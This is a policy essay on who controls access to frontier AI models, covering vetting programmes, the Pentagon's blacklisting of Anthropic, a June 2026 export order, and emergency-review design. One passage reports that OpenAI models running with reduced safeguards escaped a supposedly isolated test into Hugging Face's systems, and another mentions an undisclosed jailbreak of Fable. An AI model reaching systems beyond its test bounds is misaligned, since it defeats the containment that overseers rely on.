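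Anthropic did not go further because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards that could reliably stop attackers without also stopping defenders. It expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, so the head start would be short. Unlike the American chip controls, this refusal had a stated condition for ending it, which Anthropic has since partly met. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that by late November 2026 the company was selling the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas, and Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted organisations.

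The choice of partners also had a commercial side. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic before the launch, and Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got a powerful tool before their smaller competitors did. All of these companies run or protect software that very many people depend on, which is enough to explain their selection without assuming an improper motive. But Anthropic made the selection alone, and its two announcements describe no way for an organisation to challenge being left out.

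### Applying for access

The selection has become more orderly since then. Security workers can now apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals can join it. The middle tier is for organisations that test computer systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. The highest is for tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each of those applications with the US government.

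The criteria are public and fairly specific. A small testing firm that lacks the usual accreditations can join the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. An applicant that Anthropic refuses can keep using the general models and may reapply after seven days. However, Anthropic also decides on reapplications, and it may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

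OpenAI similarly restricts some capabilities of its best model, GPT-6 Astra. It designated Astra its first "critical" model for cybersecurity, meaning that Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In September 2026 ordinary paying customers were due to get Astra within days of its launch, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but only a small group of testers got its most powerful cyber capabilities. The US government was among them, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI declined to name the other organisations. Outsiders therefore can't ask why OpenAI chose them, as they can ask why Anthropic put CrowdStrike on its list. OpenAI also regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

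How much help security workers get from a model depends heavily on their access tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its specialised cyber version responded to a set of advanced hacking requests. The ordinary model completed 1.5% of them. The completion rate was 2% for customers approved for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and 95% for those approved for the upper tier, Daybreak Red, who used the cyber version.

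In the OpenAI forum thread *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that OpenAI's vetting system had rejected him even though he had passed the identity check. He said the system had approved a colleague on his team, and that Anthropic had approved him at once. OpenAI's support staff answered that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme "does not support retries or appeals". They later took the matter up in a private support ticket. This is a single complaint and the cause may have been a software bug, but a company can't correct a mistaken refusal if its staff can't find out why it happened.

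Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this vetting to the checks that banks make on their customers, and finds it unclear whether Anthropic wants safety or protection from lawsuits. Unlike AI developers, banks make these checks under laws that others wrote, and a regulator can examine how they do it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, treats governing as setting rules, enforcing them, resolving disputes and ensuring accountability. The developers mostly do only the first two.

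Ball proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. Ball is mainly concerned with how companies develop AI, but such a body could also hear complaints from customers who think a developer wrongly refused them.

It could also inspect the developers' own laboratories, which customer vetting does not cover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the company has since introduced stronger safeguards.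 Still, Anthropic asks outside penetration testers for background checks, restricted networks and devices that their employer controls. A rule that held developers to the same standard would require someone outside the company to check its internal tests at least as carefully.

### Refusing a customer because of its owner

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country where it doesn't offer its products. This meant that a Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore was barred like its parent. About three weeks later, the American government applied a similar 50% test to its trade blacklists, in the rule that covered Nexperia.

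Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with Chinese intelligence services, wherever they operated. In one announcement, it also warned that they could use Claude to help the Chinese military or train competing models on Claude's answers. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is some evidence of sincerity. But keeping competitors from copying a product is also an ordinary business aim.

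Ownership is a better ground for refusing a customer than nationality, because a parent company can give its subsidiary orders. But it is still a crude measure of danger. A games studio with a Chinese parent is barred, while a company that is 49% Chinese-owned can be a customer even if its Chinese shareholder effectively runs it. The studio also can't regain access by accepting audits or keeping its data elsewhere. The American rule for Malaysian data centres has the same fault.

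Companies may also refuse domestic customers because of who owns them. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a popular programming tool, and proposed doing so on 12 November. It presented the decision as a response to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. SpaceX makes the competing Grok models, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has sued OpenAI.

Anthropic had done much the same to Windsurf, another programming tool, in June 2025. When OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said computing capacity was short and it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access. Windsurf's product and its programmers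 had hardly changed in those weeks, so the refusal had been about who would own the company.

A company may generally choose not to supply a competitor, subject to competition law, but no safety argument supports such a refusal. One way to identify the real reason for a refusal is to ask what would have to change for the company to serve the customer. The required change was better safeguards in the case of Mythos and a different buyer in the case of Windsurf.

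### A prosecutor's email and an army's archive

In 2025 Microsoft had two disputes over cutting off users, one about complying with American sanctions and one in which it refused service on ethical grounds. In February President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions barred American companies from providing him with services. In May news organisations reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

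Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court, but it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned prosecutor and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. The denial and the acknowledgment can both be true, because the court and its prosecutor are different customers. Neither establishes whether Microsoft disconnected him or the court's staff did so after talking to Microsoft.

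If Microsoft acted because of the sanctions, most of the responsibility lies with the government that imposed them. But the court still has a problem, because it investigates officials of powerful states and one of those states could reach its prosecutor's email through a supplier. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

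The other dispute began in August 2025, when The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An earlier review for Microsoft had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft now ordered another review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, and that the decision didn't affect its cybersecurity work for Israel.

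In this case, Microsoft would presumably have kept selling if the customer had used its services differently. No law required it to stop, and it gave up business with a government that its own government supports. But it acted only after journalists had discovered the surveillance. Smith explained that, to respect customers' privacy, the company had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's content. A cloud company that keeps this promise will often need outside help to enforce its ethical rules. The unit had also reportedly moved the data to another provider already, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

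### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also involved surveillance, as well as weapons. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first developer to put a frontier model on its classified networks. The American military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

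The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that limiting use to lawful purposes gave too little protection, because the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life. He also argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human.

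In November the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he argued that the department's suppliers make weapons, so a model they can't use for that work puts its supply chain at risk. The limits he described would go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic named, so the two sides publicly disagree about what Anthropic is refusing.

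On 27 February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The defence department then told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic received the determination on 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

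#### Two laws and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. The law behind it covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly enforcing a contract is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it.

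The appeals court in Washington handled the other designation. In April the court declined to suspend it, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military purchases during a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

This second law covers "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the other words on the list show that "manipulate" must also involve bad intent. The majority disagreed. It held that manipulation depends on what a supplier does to a product's function, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter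 its government model after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority's reading is awkward because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some things. On that reading, OpenAI's training of Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably would also be manipulation. The law also requires, among other conditions, that the exclusion be necessary for national security, but courts seldom second-guess a defence secretary about that.

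On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before making the formal determination, and warned that no developer could keep its safety commitments if it can be blacklisted for any safeguard the department dislikes (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

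Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that a think tank close to Trump had sided with the government and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. The government told the court on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

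Meanwhile, one of the two designations is void, but the other is still in force, so military contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, though no court has assessed the loss. The company could afford to hold out, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale. Most other contractors couldn't afford to, and they will have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

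### Who decides what the military may do

The moral basis for letting a supplier refuse is that people who help with something wrong share responsibility for it. This applies to an engineer who won't work on a surveillance system as well as to the company that employs her. A supplier doesn't need authority over the customer to refuse. If the Pentagon can get the same work from another company, Anthropic's refusal determines only what Anthropic itself does. Within about a day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks.

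But Americans can't vote out Anthropic, as they can a president who misuses the military. If a government depends on a company's model for its defence, the company could end up deciding which operations go ahead. The majority in Washington was worried about this. In an opinion quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), it wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't perform functions the department considers necessary. A commander has to know beforehand what a tool will do. If five suppliers each add their own moral limits, the military might have to follow rules that no voter or legislator approved.

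These principles conflict less than the two sides suggest, as long as there is more than one supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that a dissatisfied government can choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Michael's answer is fair: if a missile maker designs parts with Claude and Claude refuses the work, the department has a problem even though it bought nothing from Anthropic. But the department could deal with that by requiring every contractor to use tools that can do the job, whoever makes them. Such a rule would treat all developers alike and affect Claude only where its limits interfere with the work.

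Blacklisting one company is harder to defend, especially if Judge Lin is right that the aim was to make an example of it. The majority in Washington rejected the claim of retaliation, so that question is unsettled. The department's conduct doesn't suggest that it found Claude very dangerous, since it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays.

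Winning an election gives a government the right to set military policy within the law, but not the right to make private companies carry it out or to punish them for objecting. The argument for elected governments also assumes that voters can judge the policy. They can't judge a secret surveillance programme, so a supplier that publicly refuses to support one may be doing voters a service.

If there were only one capable model, Anthropic's refusal would work as a veto over the military's use of AI, and the fact that a private company made the choice would no longer be enough to justify it. Congress would have a good case for setting the limits itself, after hearing from the developer in public.

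### What the builder can claim

Like a chipmaker, a model developer has a real claim to its product because of the work it put in, and it may set conditions before a customer signs up. That claim is limited because the developer trained the model on text that millions of other people wrote and drew on decades of publicly funded research. But those contributions don't give any particular customer a right to use the model.

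Building a model also gives its developer knowledge of what the model can do. Anthropic has tested Claude more than anyone else has, so a general would be foolish to ignore Amodei when he argues that it isn't reliable enough to control a weapon alone. The same goes for Anthropic's assessment of what Mythos could do to a power grid. But knowing how Claude works gives Anthropic no special insight into how much surveillance a free country should allow. Like any citizen, the company can refuse to help with surveillance, but others need not defer to its view of where the limit should be.

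A developer's work and knowledge don't settle what it owes people who already depend on it. A doctor can usually decline a new patient, but has to give an existing one time to find somebody else. The notice in these cases has varied widely. Windsurf got less than five days, and Cursor would get about eleven weeks. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to replace Claude, which roughly indicates how long a large organisation thinks it needs. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers in allied countries had no warning and no remedy in their contracts when the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models. They recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access in advance.

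Companies could ask for the same thing. A hospital or a software firm might insist on six months' notice, written reasons and an outside arbitrator before it builds its work around a hosted model. As with the invented pump company Valmer, a developer could still act first in an emergency and face review afterwards, for instance if it saw a vetted customer using Mythos to break into a power company without permission. A change of owner is not that kind of emergency, since SpaceX's purchase of Cursor did not make Cursor's users any more dangerous.

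## The American order that closed two AI models to foreigners, June 2026

Anthropic itself chose the customers for Mythos Preview, but two months later the American government decided who could use the models that followed. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, it was a version of the restricted Mythos 5 with safeguards that refused risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry or passed them to an older model. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody.

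### From the release to the return

American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the testing totalled thousands of hours and claims that nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards broadly. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

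The government then learned of a way round the safeguards, reportedly from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the danger grave and said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, but Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the method narrow and said that what it revealed was minor and that other public models could reveal the same. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and considers the facts unclear.

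At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so Americans lost access too. Its older models stayed available.

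Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On the Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable on 1 July.

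Axios noted after the second letter that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. The last letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release later models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

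### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

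Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for a rule that also covered civilians in Norway.

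Export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If Anthropic gives its model weights to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, called a "deemed export". (The rule doesn't cover foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.) Lawyers mostly accept that controls could cover the weights. But a customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay with Anthropic.

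Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology doesn't release it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code the programmer wrote. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely wasn't an export if the user received no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS could already control remote use.

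The government had two possible answers. The first is that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign company can put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a practice known as distillation. But distillation resembles the laborious work of reconstructing a program from its object code, which the rule leaves out. The second answer, from Rozenshtein, is better. Controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use certain items, so a reply that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. This would justify controlling dangerous replies, but it would justify blocking a request for help with a tenancy agreement only if nothing short of a complete ban could stop dangerous replies from reaching foreigners. That depends on how well Fable's safeguards worked.

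No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the company had dropped the case by 7 July because the order had been lifted. The government could therefore use the same theory again, and any short order may end before a judge can rule on it. When BIS acted against rented computing in November, it attached its conditions to the chips, which are goods it clearly controls. With a hosted model, it has no comparable item to attach conditions to.

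### A danger from anyone, a ban on foreigners

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that Chinese, Russian or other hostile military intelligence services would use the models. That fear was reasonable, since Anthropic itself had held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had brought the order on itself, arguing that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe it.

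The letter was poorly matched to the danger, though. An American criminal could exploit a way round the safeguards as easily as a Russian officer could, yet the letter left Americans free to use Fable. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. The letter also barred British and Canadian security workers who were using the models to find flaws before attackers did.

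Officials may have expected and wanted a complete shutdown. Congress has given no agency a general power to recall an AI model, but an export law was available. If that was the plan, the government used its power over foreigners to cut off Americans as well, which Congress had never authorized it to do.

Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. But the government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders compare its account with Anthropic's.

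Anthropic didn't deny that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar process earlier that month, with outside risk assessment and protection against political favouritism. The company had a lot to lose, having just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so its claim that the weakness was minor needs checking as much as the government's claim that it was serious.

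Some observers saw the order as revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that reading by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. But the government also put pressure on OpenAI, which makes revenge less likely as the only motive. On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had requested this. The government still treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order, with threatened prosecutions, after its own.

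### Allies without a vote or a contract

The order applied to allies and enemies alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable, but three days after the launch the British public couldn't use it. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models.

The exemptions of 26 June didn't help allies much either. Anthropic described the organisations that got Mythos 5 back as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. A foreign electricity company that wanted it for the same purpose presumably had to wait for the order's withdrawal on 30 June.

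Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the country producing them can withdraw within days, even from its allies. They don't claim that the June shutdown did great damage to allied defences. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, such as outdated software, that defenders can fix without Fable. They worry about what will happen as defenders come to rely on these models. The obvious protection is an open-weight model that a country runs on its own computers, but the leading ones now come from Chinese companies. The order was meant to keep American AI from China, but it may have given American allies a reason to use Chinese models.

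No allied government seems to have protested formally in public, although Lutnick and Amodei were both due at the G7 meetings in France while the models were off. Allies may have complained in private. Like Malaysia with its data centres, they also had a reason to be polite, because only Washington could restore their access to the models.

### The executive order and the framework nobody can read

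Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that promised a gentler approach. The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. It would work as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
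2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building will count.
3. If it will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets it.
4. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

A draft in May had allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states explicitly that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But it leaves the government's other legal powers intact, so Lutnick could demand a licence from Anthropic ten days later without formally contradicting the order.

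Both leading developers welcomed the order. OpenAI also called for compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article adds that compulsory reviews would suit large companies, which can best afford them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government with a say in who gets early access could use that power against companies it dislikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

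The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. The order had classified the hacking test but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies in the process get the details, but allies and smaller developers have to guess. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it lets developers share models with foreign governments. If it doesn't, Britain's institute could no longer test a model like Fable before its launch.

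Sources leaked part of the framework to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. That exclusion is backwards as a safety rule, because review before release matters most for open models. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours. The exclusion does make sense as support for open research, or as a recognition that Chinese developers wouldn't cooperate anyway.

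The reviews may also not be voluntary in practice. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, S&P Global reported. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. After seeing Anthropic lose its two best models on a Friday evening, other developers will probably agree to a 30-day review. They would then be obeying a licensing system that Congress hasn't passed and whose rules aren't public.

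Congress has started to consider a formal power. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

### Does urgency excuse the order?

The Commerce Department was better authorised to make this decision than Anthropic was to pick the partners for Mythos Preview, because the department belongs to an elected government and was acting under a statute, although it may have gone beyond what the statute allows. That authorisation gave foreign users little reason to accept the decision.

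The order also had a genuine safety purpose, unlike the American deals over chip revenue. That purpose did not require covering every foreigner, though it may have required covering Americans as well.

It is harder to judge whether the department treated developers equally without seeing its evidence. Anthropic claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no controls, could find the same flaws. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). It asked whether his department had tested all models against the same standard and whether it had sent similar letters to other developers. It also asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had seen it and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the order. An affected company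 should be able to find all this in the order itself.

The order failed the test of giving reasons and allowing an appeal. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only spoken evidence. The company could negotiate or apply for a licence, but either way it had to go to the department that had issued the order. Accountability was a little better, since members of Congress questioned Kessler in public. By then the models had been back for two weeks, and customers had received no compensation.

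The best defence of all this is that there was no time for a public consultation. A way round a model's safeguards can spread online within hours, and an official who believes it turns a public chatbot into a weapon shouldn't wait. Valmer, the invented pump company, also had to act on a Friday, and it was entitled to refuse service before its review panel could meet.

But Valmer had to announce its reasons that weekend. Urgency can excuse acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why the government gave no written reasons over the next two weeks. The government had tested Fable before the launch, so it already knew something about the model. It also had time to negotiate with Anthropic nearly every day, and could have given the same evidence to an independent technical panel.

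Secrecy is a better excuse than lack of time, because attackers could have learned the method from published details. But it doesn't justify withholding those details from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem, or from a reviewer with a security clearance.

### What a fair emergency order would contain

American aviation law already has a procedure for this kind of decision. If the regulator thinks an airline is dangerous, it can suspend the airline's certificate at once. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there was an emergency. The board must rule within five days, and the planes stay on the ground until it does. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had an answer by 19 June, eleven days before Lutnick withdrew his order.

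An AI version would need grounds that the government had published beforehand. One might be that a tester has bypassed a model's safeguards and reached a dangerous ability that no freely available model offers. The comparison with freely available models would have forced the government to address Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 on the first day. It would also protect developers from having to recall a model over every flaw, which matters because Anthropic doubts that anyone can currently build perfect safeguards.

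The order should then do no more than is needed to remove the danger. Fable already passed some risky requests to an older model. The government could have told Anthropic to do the same with all cybersecurity requests, for users of every nationality, while engineers worked on a repair. That might have failed if the safeguards couldn't recognise the requests, and a full shutdown for a few days would then have been reasonable. Either way, Anthropic's foreign engineers should have kept their access, because the company may have needed them for the repair.

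An order like this should lapse after a week or so unless the reviewers extend it, and the government should have to prove that it is still necessary. American law has a precedent in film censorship. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor has to go to court promptly and justify a ban, instead of leaving the cinema to sue. The June order put that burden on Legion, which had to go to court first even though it had far less information than the government. With a deadline, a dangerous model could return because the reviewers were slow, so they should be able to grant a short extension within a day.

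Whatever the outcome, the government should publish what it feared and what changed, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. If the reviewers find that officials had no reasonable basis for the order, customers should be able to claim compensation for their losses. Compensating them for every honest mistake would go too far, because officials worried about the cost may hesitate when the danger is real.

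Foreign customers and governments would need a right to be heard as well, since they were the only people the June order named and had the least say in it. The review panel could include testers from allied countries, which would also make it harder for Washington to use an emergency against a company it dislikes. Britain's institute already knew Fable's safeguards and could probably have told the panel within days whether the new weakness was as serious as Sacks claimed.

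## Consortia of companies that enforce rules

AI companies could try to enforce safety rules together, without waiting for a government order like the one of June 2026. Suppose Nvidia and the largest cloud companies agreed to supply only developers whose models pass a common set of safety tests. One cloud company acting alone would achieve little, because a reckless developer could rent chips from a competitor. If they all refused, the developer would have no large supplier left, and none of them would lose the sale to another.

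Such an agreement would work because competitors act together, which also makes it suspect under American antitrust law. A single company may usually choose its customers, but section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree not to supply somebody are conducting a group boycott. Two old Supreme Court cases, one about railways and one about dresses, show what a consortium would have to do to comply.

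### The railways that held the river crossings

Twenty-four railway lines met at St Louis, Missouri, but none ran through it. About half ended on the Illinois side of the Mississippi, and the railways could not each afford to build a bridge. For a time they could choose between the Eads Bridge, the Merchants' Bridge and the Wiggins Ferry Company's boats, each with its own connecting tracks.

In 1889 six railways and the financier Jay Gould set up the Terminal Railroad Association, which bought all three. Congress had tried to keep the Merchants' Bridge independent by barring shareholders of other bridge companies from owning it, but it later dropped the condition, and the association took control. When the Rock Island railway tried to buy the ferry company to get its own route into the city, the association's owners bid against it, then let it join them.

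Any railway could pay a toll to use the bridges, but it could reach them only over the association's tracks. The U.S. Supreme Court described these tracks as standing "just outside the gateway" in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). The association had fourteen owners by then, and a newcomer could join only if all of them agreed. Outsiders apparently paid the same rates as the owners, but no contract guaranteed them those rates. The association also added a charge to most freight crossing the river from within about a hundred miles, which put St Louis manufacturers at a disadvantage.

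The Court accepted joint terminals in principle, since they saved money and kept duplicate tracks from cutting up the city. It objected that some of the railways that had to use the crossings controlled them while the rest had no say. It held that the arrangement would be lawful if the association acted as the "impartial agent" of every railway that depended on it.

The government wanted the Court to break up the association. Instead, the Court gave the railways ninety days to propose new terms:

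- Any existing or future railway could become an owner on equal terms.
- A railway that didn't want to be an owner could use the crossings on nearly the same terms as the owners.
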